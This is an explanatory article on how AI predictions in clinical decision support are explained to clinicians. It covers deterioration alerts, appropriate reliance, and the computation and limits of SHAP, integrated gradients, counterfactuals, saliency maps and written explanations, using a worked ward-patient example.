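# Explaining AI predictions to clinicians: usability, trust and differences in how explanations are read

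## What clinical AI systems show, and what an explanation is for

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information, predictions or advice about a specific patient. Older systems apply rules written by people, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders drug Y for a patient who takes drug X. Many newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to the records of past patients, and the model then uses a new patient's data to produce a risk, a diagnosis or a proposed treatment. Nobody wrote the rule that links the data to the output, and in a large model nobody can find it simply by inspecting the model. Developers therefore often add a chart, a coloured image or a few sentences to explain why the system gave this output for this patient. Whether the explanation is found to help the clinician depends a good deal on how researchers test it.

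### The example patient

A hypothetical 71-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 2 a.m., the hospital's monitoring model estimates his risk of deterioration at 30%, compared with 5% for the average patient. His respiratory rate has risen from 16 to 24 breaths a minute since the evening. His heart rate is 104, and his blood pressure and temperature are normal.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes the use of the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the system uses 31 measures from the electronic record to produce a score from 0 to 100. The score reflects a patient's risk of any of four events: a call to the rapid response team (staff who come to a ward when a patient gets suddenly worse), a transfer to intensive care, cardiopulmonary arrest, or death. When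 a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who then met and worked through a checklist. The hospital chose 65 because a validation study had found precision and recall of 20% at that cutoff, meaning that about one flagged patient in five went on to have an event and the alert caught about one event in five.

Without an explanation, the night nurse sees only the patient's name and a score six times the average. She doesn't know why the model flagged this patient and not the man in the next bed, who had the same operation, or why it did so now, when the score at midnight was 12%. The data may also be wrong, for example because someone typed 24 instead of 14. She still has to decide whether to call a doctor, repeat the measurements, or look in again in an hour.

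Data quality is a practical concern. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that vital signs and laboratory results often reach the record late or inconsistently, and that common early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events in adult inpatients, though the figures vary widely between hospitals. Deciding how to respond to a score is harder still, because even if a predicted risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated, 70 of every 100 patients with that score will not deteriorate. Clinicians in HIV care, interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether and how to act.

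Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed an Australian prototype to 14 intensive care doctors and nurses. Its model predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that the hospital's existing early warning score will trigger. One part of the screen lists patients at risk, with their vital signs over the last 24 hours. Another shows the three factors that contributed most to a patient's prediction, in order of contribution. These factors partly explain why the model flagged a patient, but the nurse still has to work out what to do next.

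### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is anything a system shows, besides its output, to indicate why it gave that output for a particular patient. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, define it more strictly, requiring that an explanation accurately approximate the system's model and be comprehensible to a human. By that definition, a chart that misrepresents the model would not count as an explanation, even a bad one. Clinicians do get such charts, so the looser definition is more useful for asking what explanations do.

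Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, who were designing a diagnostic system for child health, list 20 pieces of information that clinicians might use. Among them are the evidence for and against the diagnosis, its certainty, other diagnoses that fit, similar cases, and the value of a finding that would have changed the diagnosis. One item, how the system determined that a finding was present, directly addresses the nurse's doubt about the data. None of the 20 covers what has changed since the last reading or what to do next. Those omissions are reasonable in a list about diagnosis, but a clinician would have both questions about a patient whose risk changes overnight.

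Some models can be interpreted without a separate explanation method. *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) gives linear models, decision rules and decision trees as examples, but adds that people struggle to interpret even these when the inputs are numerous or very mixed, as they often are in healthcare. For more complex models, developers use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, approximates how the model behaves. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the prediction up or down from a reference value. For the man on the ward, an attribution chart might divide the 25-percentage-point difference between 5% and 30% among his respiratory rate, heart rate, age and other inputs. For an X-ray, the usual form is a saliency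 map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most affected the output.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. For example, it might show that respiratory rate and age affect the predicted risk most across all patients. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as one man's 30% predicted risk at two in the morning. A global explanation helps a hospital decide whether to buy the system, but a nurse can't use it to learn why the model flagged this man and not his neighbour, because it is the same for both.

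Jia and colleagues give the most demanding account of what an explanation is for. It should help the clinician accept a correct prediction, and notice and reject a wrong one, so that the clinician and the system together do better than either alone. An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing helps only with accepting correct predictions, and doesn't protect patients from the model's mistakes.

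### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

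*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of an explanation that is correct about the model but implausible to a clinician. Suppose an image classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the scan. A saliency map that highlights the background would look absurd to a radiologist looking for a tumour. But it would correctly show what the model relies on, and it would be very useful because it would expose a classifier that nobody should use. Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore want developers to evaluate correctness and plausibility independently.

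Conversely, an explanation can make medical sense without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined clinical language models that cite medical concepts as reasons for their answers. Only 19.2% of the symptoms they cited had driven the answer. The share was 31.8% for anatomical concepts, the best of the reported categories. A doctor who checked the cited reasons against medical knowledge could therefore have learned little about the model.

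On the ward, an explanation can seem plausible without being faithful to the model, and staff may not notice. Imagine that the model's risk for the 71-year-old rose mainly because someone ordered a blood lactate test at half past one, which staff tend to do when they are already worried. A chart that attributed the rise to his breathing would be plausible but unfaithful. The nurse might well dismiss a faithful chart as odd, because it would attribute the rise to the test order. CONCERN, a deterioration predictor that two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system introduced in 2020, uses signs of staff concern deliberately. It models nurses' documentation because nurses change how they write when a patient worries them, according to *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*. A faithful explanation of such a score would partly show the nurse her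 own concern.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude to a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the clinician follows the system's advice, adjusts towards it or rejects it. A nurse can rate a monitoring model highly and still reject its alert because she has just watched the patient walk to the bathroom and back. A junior doctor who has little trust in the model may still visit the patient because hospital policy requires a visit after an alert. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how far people relied on AI systems, but not how much they trusted them.

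Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured it, and they distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). They warn against using agreement with the system as a proxy for appropriate reliance.

Doctors who agree with a system more often don't necessarily use it better. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Doctor A follows it every time, so she is right 80 times. Doctor B follows 70 of the 80 right answers and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. He agrees with the system 75 times but is right 85 times, since rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer yields the right one. Doctor A would score higher on agreement, but Doctor B makes fewer mistakes, and only he told good advice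 from bad. A hospital that judged an explanation by how much it raised trust or agreement could end up training its staff to follow the system even when it is wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Asan and colleagues that draws the same conclusion about attitudes, that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

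The calculation works because each question has a known answer. With a 30% risk, one patient's outcome can't show whether the estimate was right. If the man is fine in the morning, that does not make the alert wrong, and a nurse who chose to wait at two o'clock may still have been reasonable even if he collapses.

### Two senses of monitoring

The software monitors the patient by recomputing his risk as new measurements arrive. The clinician also monitors the software, watching for outputs that make no sense, missing data and signs that the model has started to perform badly. The European Union's AI Act addresses this second task in its article on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware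 of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically. An explanation could help with either task. A nurse can go to the bedside if a chart points to a rising respiratory rate, or check the record if it points to an impossible temperature.

Monitoring over days differs from a single diagnosis most obviously in the number of outputs. A radiologist gets one output per scan. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, nearly all of which nobody needs to see. The threshold determines how many become alerts, and the number varies a lot. In *P-WIN deployment*, a children's intensive care unit ran a model every 30 minutes from January to April 2026. It detected 73% of 99 critical events between 1 and 24 hours ahead, at 0.21 alerts per patient-day, which would be about four alerts a day in a unit with 20 patients. False alarms are a bigger problem with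 NEWS2, the early warning score used for adults across the National Health Service in England, which produces many false positives according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, where staff stop giving warnings much attention and may leave even a good explanation unread.

The data also keep changing, so the chart may rank respiratory rate first at 2:00 and heart rate first at 2:15, even though the patient looks much the same. Rahman and colleagues note that post hoc explanations can be overly sensitive to small changes in the inputs, so a new top factor may reflect the explanation method more than the patient's condition. After a shift change, the day nurse inherits a score, and perhaps an explanation, based on measurements she did not take. She needs to know what has happened since midnight,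 which a chart of the current score does not show.

Time pressure also complicates the legal status of these systems. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, adds that the FDA doubts whether software for time-critical decisions can meet this condition, and that the agency has not defined "time-critical". It is therefore unclear how the condition applies to a model that predicts trouble 6 to 18 hours ahead,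 as Stanford's does. The FDA's doubt is sensible, though, because an explanation is of little use to a clinician who doesn't have time to check it.

### Usability, and what each kind of study can measure

Usability, as defined in the international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018), is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they achieve the goals. Efficiency concerns the resources they use, such as time and effort. Satisfaction is how far their responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a property of the product. The same attribution chart might suit a consultant who reviews the 71-year-old's case at a desk but not the night nurse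 with eight other patients.

No single kind of study captures all of this. Interviews show what clinicians want, what they object to and how they reason about a screen, including things the researchers had not thought to ask, but they are poor evidence of how clinicians behave. The 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues looked at scenarios on a desktop prototype with no patient waiting, which the researchers list as a limitation. Fourteen people are also too few to establish how common an opinion is.

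In rating studies, clinicians score explanations for clarity, satisfaction or trust, and researchers use the scores to compare formats. A clinician who sees only the explanation can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model, so an explanation that misdescribes the model can still score highly.

Researchers mostly measure reliance with vignettes, which are written patient cases used in place of real patients. They know the right answer, decide in advance when the system's advice will be wrong, and vary the explanation while holding the case constant. Many record the participant's judgement before showing the advice, so they can tell whether the system persuaded the participant or the participant already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used such a sequence. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, however, so they provide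 only weak evidence about clinicians. Vignettes also leave out the clinician's other patients, earlier false alarms and the disruption of waking a colleague.

Researchers can watch clinicians at work or check logs of clicks and orders to see whether anyone opened the explanation, how long the response took and what the team did next. They can rarely tell whether the team was right to do it. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* points out that a prediction about a patient's course can influence the outcome it predicts. If a nurse responds to an alert by calling a doctor, and the patient gets antibiotics within an hour and is well by morning, the record will show an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

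## How charts and highlighted images are computed from a model

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that over 80% used post hoc methods, typically SHAP or, for images, Grad-CAM. Whoever sets up one of these methods must first make several mathematical choices, and these can change which factor ranks highest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that users rarely see these choices.

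### Dividing a risk between two inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the prediction is what they earn. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

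Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the predicted risk when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in predicted risk when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights the groups so that the result equals the average change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose the model for the 71-year-old man on the ward used only two inputs, his respiratory rate and his blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The predicted risk is 0.05 with neither input known, 0.15 with lactate only, 0.12 with respiratory rate only, and 0.30 with both. The inputs can become known in two orders, lactate first or respiratory rate first.

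| Order | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 |
| Respiratory rate first | 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 | 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Lactate alone raises the predicted risk by 10 percentage points, and respiratory rate alone raises it by 7. Together they raise it to 25 points above average, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. Whichever input is added second gets the extra 8 points, so averaging over both orders gives each input 4 of them. Lactate therefore gets 14 points in total and respiratory rate gets 11.

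Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per input, only this division meets three conditions at once. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never shrinks when the model changes in a way that makes the input matter more. Calculating the shares exactly can take a lot of computation. A model with 31 inputs, as many as the Epic Deterioration Index uses, has over two billion groups of inputs, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

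### What the 14 points do not mean

Removing the lactate result from the full model lowers the man's risk by 18 points, to 12%, although a nurse might reasonably expect a drop of 14 points, to 16%. Removing respiratory rate instead lowers it by 15 points. The two reductions add up to 33 points, more than the 25 to be divided between the inputs, because each includes the 8 points that depend on both.

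The 14 points also don't measure lactate's effect on the patient. If fluids brought his lactate down while a leak in his bowel went untreated, the predicted risk would fall, but he might be in just as much danger. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a page of SHAP's documentation that Lundberg co-wrote, warn against using attributions to decide what to change. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reproduce a well-known example in which a model treated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia, because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. A faithful chart for such a model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, which would be a terrible reason to send a patient home.

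The shares also depend on the reference value, here the average patient's 5%. A developer could equally compare the man with other patients who have had bowel surgery, many of whom have a raised lactate. Suppose the risk is then 10% with neither input known, 17% with lactate only, 20% with respiratory rate only, and still 30% with both. Lactate now gets 8.5 points and respiratory rate 11.5, so their order on the chart reverses, although the man and the model are the same. The developer could also use the man's own measurements at midnight, when his score was 12%. The chart would then split the 18-point rise since midnight between the two inputs, which is closer to what the night nurse wants to know.

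Another choice is how to handle values treated as "not known". Most models can't run with an input left blank, so the software has to fill it in. One approach draws the missing values from other patients, ignoring the values already known. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that this creates combinations unlike anything in the training data. For example, the software might combine one patient's systolic blood pressure with a higher mean pressure from another. No real patient could have both values, but the model's output for that combination would still affect the explanation.

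The alternative is to draw the missing values only from patients who match on the known ones. This keeps the combinations realistic, but an input the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, tested a simple model of diabetes progression built from the data of 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the matching approach still gave them credit. Replacing missing inputs with fixed reference values gave all seven zero credit.

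Duplicated inputs can also change how important a measurement looks on a chart, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the hospital record holds the same respiratory rate twice, once from the nurse's chart and once from the bedside monitor. When I put the ward numbers through the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, lactate rises from 14 points to 15.3, and each copy of respiratory rate gets 4.8. Lactate now looks about three times as important as either copy. Exact duplicates may be rare, but overlapping measurements are common in medicine. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of calcium in the coronary arteries, notes that correlations between its predictors may have affected their individual SHAP contributions.

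### Explaining measurements taken over time

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) applied three explanation methods to a model that estimates a ward patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses 55 inputs and takes each patient's data as a grid, with a row for each measurement and a column for each time. The team trained it on 284,302 admissions.

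For feature attribution they used integrated gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the predicted risk changes when one value changes slightly. The method needs a reference grid, and Brown and colleagues took the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases. The software moves the whole grid in small steps from the reference values to the patient's values and computes the gradient for every cell at every step. It then averages each cell's gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that cell moved. In symbols, with *x* for the patient's values, *x′* for the reference and *f* for the model:

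$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference prediction. Each cell gets its own number, so a respiratory rate of 24 at two o'clock can count for more than a rate of 16 the evening before. The method needs a model with gradients, which rules out the tree-based models many hospitals use.

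As with SHAP, using a single typical case as the reference is debatable. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues that one widely used version of the Shapley value requires averaging attributions over many reference cases. Using one average case gives the same result only if the model is linear.

A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to a patient's measurements would bring the model's prediction below a chosen threshold. Brown and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk and used a method called CoMTE. The software replaces some of the patient's measurements with those of another patient from a sample of 100 training cases, and looks for the smallest number of replacements that brings the prediction below the threshold. Their example took four replacements: a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, a higher systolic blood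 pressure and a lower concentration of delivered oxygen. A counterfactual should not be read as a treatment plan, because a change that lowers the model's estimate, such as turning down the oxygen, could harm the patient.

Anchors, a method that produces rule-based explanations, looks for a few conditions that are likely to keep the prediction above a threshold even when other values change. One of the resulting rules required a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, delivered oxygen above 21%, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. While these conditions hold, changes to other values are unlikely to bring the patient below the 95th percentile. The rule does not show what would happen if one of the conditions stopped holding.

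In the two-input example, if the ward's alert goes off at 20%, returning either lactate or respiratory rate to its reference value cancels it. There are then two equally short counterfactuals, and the rule needs both findings. If the alert goes off at 14%, replacing lactate is the only single change that cancels it, and "lactate is high" is a sufficient rule by itself. A hospital that adjusts its threshold to reduce false alarms will therefore also change these explanations, but not the SHAP values.

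### Colouring an image

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel according to the gradient, which measures how much the output, such as the score for pneumonia, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The result is often a scatter of bright dots that is hard to match to anatomy.

Grad-CAM gives smoother pictures. It was designed for networks that convert an image step by step into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a learned pattern, such as a texture or an edge. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the pneumonia score depends on each grid in the last stack. It adds the grids together, weighted by those strengths, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the original image as a layer of colour. In ResNet, a common type of network, the last grids are 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The soft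 outline of a highlighted area comes from the stretching and does not trace the edge of anything in the lung.

Other methods alter the image and track how the model's output changes. LIME, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, divides the picture into patches and replaces some of them with the average of the neighbouring pixels. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. LIME has to run the original model many times, and its explanation depends on where the software draws the patches. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls saliency maps and attributions "provisional approximations" of the regions that influenced a prediction.

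### Drawing the result

A set of attributions is a list of numbers that developers can chart in several ways. A bar chart gives each input a bar that points right if the input raised the risk and left if it lowered it. A waterfall plot stacks the bars end to end, from the reference value to the prediction, so the man's chart would climb from 5% through 19% to 30%. A force plot puts everything on one horizontal line, with the inputs that raise the risk on one side and those that lower it on the other. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, uses waterfall and force plots for single patients and other charts for the model as a whole.

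Unlike these charts, a heatmap has an obvious place for time. Each row is a measurement, each column is an hour, and colour shows the size of each attribution. But 55 inputs over 24 hourly columns make 1,320 cells, and most of them show very small attributions.

Developers therefore shorten the list of inputs. Brown and colleagues showed the five inputs with the largest attributions, plus any that appeared in the other two explanations for the same patient. Rahman and colleagues tested an Australian prototype that showed three. A short list is quicker to read, and most clinicians in Brown's study preferred one, but the bars no longer add up to the prediction. If the three longest bars account for 12 of 25 points, the chart leaves out the other 13. A final bar labelled "all other inputs" would easily fix this.

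The same colour can mean different things in different charts. In the force plots that SHAP's software draws, red marks an input that raises the prediction. In a SHAP summary plot, such as the one in the coronary calcium study, red marks a high value of the input, so a dangerously low blood pressure would appear in blue even where it raises the predicted risk. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed data scientists charts in which red bars marked inputs that lowered the prediction. Brown and colleagues drew the patient's real values in blue and the counterfactual values in red. A clinician who learned one of these conventions could easily misread a chart that uses another.

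Many models work internally in log-odds, a scale on which the man's rise in risk from 5% to 30% is 2.1 rather than 25 percentage points. Few clinicians could interpret a bar labelled 1.2 on that scale. Brown and colleagues rescaled their attributions to standard deviations, so the delivered oxygen at 25.8 hours had a score of 4.5, meaning that its contribution to the risk was 4.5 standard deviations above the average cell's. Readers can use these scores to compare cells, but they can't tell how much of the risk the oxygen accounts for.

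Attributions are also computed without reference to normal ranges. A bar for respiratory rate is more useful with "24 breaths a minute, normal 12 to 20" beside it, because the nurse can then judge the finding without the model. In the rule above, though, the cutoffs for lactate (1.4) and heart rate (92) are both within the ranges that hospitals usually treat as normal. A clinician could take that for a mistake, but a model may well predict risk from a combination of values that aren't alarming individually.

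### Testing faithfulness and stability

A deletion test checks faithfulness by removing the inputs with the largest attributions and seeing whether the prediction changes more than it does when other inputs are removed. The two-input chart passes, since removing lactate lowers the risk by 18 points and removing respiratory rate lowers it by 15. But deletion again gives the model combinations of values that no patient could have. A stricter test, Remove and Retrain, trains a new model without the top inputs and measures how much accuracy it loses. Krishna and colleagues note that people who use post hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they can't run this test. The new model may also compensate for a missing input with a correlated one, which makes an important input look unnecessary.

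A simple way to check a saliency map is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the method mostly reflects the edges and contrasts of the image and little of what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such checks among the known faults of attribution methods. They also report that researchers comparing methods on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which is most faithful.

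*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models, even exact Shapley values give credit to an input that is irrelevant to the prediction and zero to one that is relevant. The proof doesn't show how often a hospital would encounter such a case. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who deliberately built discriminatory models whose SHAP explanations looked fair. The models discriminated on a protected characteristic in realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that SHAP generates.

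Stability tests make a small change to the input and check whether the explanation changes much. In an extreme case, Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data and recomputed the version of the Shapley value that matches patients on known inputs. Every input then received the same credit. The noise had made each patient's values unique, so any one value identified the patient. The first input in each order therefore received the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average, and averaging over all orders gave each input an equal share. Smoothing the data reduces the problem, but the amount of smoothing then affects the result.

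A large change in an explanation after a small change in the input can be correct. If the model's output jumps when a patient's respiratory rate goes from 23 to 24, a faithful chart should change sharply too. A test of an explanation's stability therefore has to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the prediction.

Studies with clinicians rarely report tests like these. Brown and colleagues ran each method with its default settings and checked the explanations for face validity, meaning whether they seemed plausible.

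### Why two methods can give different reasons

Two methods can disagree about the main reason for the same prediction without either containing an error, even when both add up correctly and start from the same reference. Let *a* and *b* stand for the man's lactate and respiratory rate, each running from 0 at the reference value to 1 at his actual value, and suppose the model computes his risk as 0.05 + 0.10*a* + 0.07*b* + 0.08*ab*³. This formula gives the four predictions used earlier. The Shapley calculation uses only those four, and gives lactate 14 points and respiratory rate 11. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between. Because of the cube, most of the combined effect appears only as respiratory rate nears its actual value, so this method assigns more of that effect to respiratory rate. It gives lactate 12 points and respiratory rate 13.

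Krishna and colleagues use the term "disagreement problem" for cases where methods explain the same prediction differently. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it. They measured disagreement among six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One measure is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. Another counts only the shared inputs that hold the same position in both lists. If one chart lists lactate, breathing and heart rate, and another lists breathing, lactate and age, the first measure is two thirds and the second is zero.

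The amount of disagreement varied widely. For a neural network that processed news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, were almost unrelated (0.001). When the researchers asked data scientists how they dealt with such conflicts, 86% of the answers either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or were some form of "I don't know". None of the data were clinical, so these figures don't show how often a hospital's own charts would conflict. Conflicts there have the same cause, which is that the methods rest on different assumptions.

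A better attribution method probably won't end the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead tries training the model so that different methods agree about it more often. This might spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. When methods do disagree, a clinician who sees only one chart won't find out.

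### Whether a post hoc explanation can justify a decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that post hoc methods may help developers study a model over many cases but cannot show whether an individual decision is reliable. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows a doctor which part of the image the model used, but not whether it used a sign of pneumonia or an irrelevant detail in the same place. The doctor will tend to assume that the model used what she would have looked at. The explanation is also an approximation, and the size of its own error for a given patient is unknown. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended that hospitals rely on thorough validation of the model instead.

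One reply is that all useful explanations simplify. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable, quote a comparison with the ideal gas law, which omits a great deal but still helps people understand real gases. They accept the comparison and add that medical science is full of such simplifications. I don't think this answers the objection, because engineers know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, while an attribution chart doesn't show whether it fails for a particular patient.

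Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions. This would help a hospital committee decide whether to trust a system's charts, but it would do little to help a nurse on a night shift.

Some writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review defend explanations on different grounds. They argue that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an unexplained output has no rational way to resolve the disagreement, and may follow the machine just to avoid blame. Others reply that the doctor remains free to reject the output, with or without an explanation.

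Blackman and Veerapen side with the second group. They would not let an unexplained system act by itself, but they see no need for explanations when a clinician makes the decision. Their main comparison is with clinical practice guidelines. They say about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence, yet doctors still weigh them sensibly against everything else they know. The comparison is only partly fair, because a guideline states which patients it applies to and what should trigger the advice. A doctor can therefore see when her patient doesn't fit, which she can't do with an unexplained score of 30%.

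They also argue that requiring explainability can never improve performance and may reduce it, because the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is mathematically true, and it counts against a rule that hospitals may use only simple models. It does not apply to post hoc explanations, which do not change the model or its accuracy.

Their most interesting argument is a dilemma about treatment recommendations. Either the clinician has other information and can weigh the output without an explanation, or she has none and can't assess the explanation. The night nurse falls between these cases because she has some information and can quickly get more, but not about everything at once. If the chart lists respiratory rate first, she can count the man's breaths for a minute and find out whether the 24 was a typing error. For that purpose, the chart only has to show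 a measurement that the model really used, not justify the 30%. An unfaithful chart could lead her to check the wrong measurement.

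## How written explanations are produced and checked

A written explanation gives the reasons for a prediction in sentences instead of bars or colours. Developers can fill a fixed template with attributions, ask a language model to put them into prose, or ask a language model to both make the prediction and justify it. Only the template guarantees that the text matches the attributions.

### Filling in a template

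In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for explaining predictions from QCancer, which estimates a patient's risk of cancer. For one fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and trouble swallowing, the predicted risk was 31.9%. The software listed the six inputs with the largest attributions, using the same sentence pattern for each. The first line was "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)".

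For the 71-year-old man on the ward, whose two-input chart gave lactate 14 points and respiratory rate 11, a template could produce this:

> The predicted risk is 30%, compared with 5% for the average patient. Lactate adds 14 percentage points, and respiratory rate (24 breaths a minute) adds 11.

The program copies every number from the attribution method, so the text is exactly as faithful to the model as the SHAP values are.

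The wording can still mislead. The six percentages in the QCancer example add up to 108, for a predicted risk of 31.9%. They come from Occlusion-1, a method that returns one input at a time to its reference value and measures how far the prediction falls. The falls overlap, as they did for the ward patient's lactate and respiratory rate. Rago and colleagues explained above the list that each figure describes a change to one input alone, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the figures for shares of the risk. Three decimal places also suggest far more precision than a cancer prediction has. But a developer who notices such a problem can fix it for every patient by changing the template once.

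### Asking a language model for the prose

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system for heart rhythm disorders that follows the usual steps for producing a written explanation. The software runs the prediction model, computes a SHAP value for each input and ranks the inputs by the size of those values. It then builds a prompt containing the prediction, the reference value and the top inputs, with each input's name, measured value, SHAP value and direction of effect. A language model uses the prompt to write a short report for the clinician.

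Other developers put more information into the prompt. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined SHAP values with statistics about the whole patient group to explain why a psychiatric patient might return to the emergency department within 30 days. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) added the patient's clinical notes and a curated collection of medical knowledge to explain a model that predicts death from acute heart failure.

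Only the prompt ties this kind of text to the prediction model. The language model reads the attributions but doesn't run the model that produced them, and nothing forces it to copy them correctly. For the man on the ward, it might write a faithful sentence:

> His lactate adds 14 percentage points to the predicted risk and his respiratory rate adds 11, raising the total from the average patient's 5% to 30%.

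It might also write this, with the added claim in bold:

> His raised lactate and rapid breathing have pushed his predicted risk up to 30%, **because he is developing sepsis after his bowel operation**.

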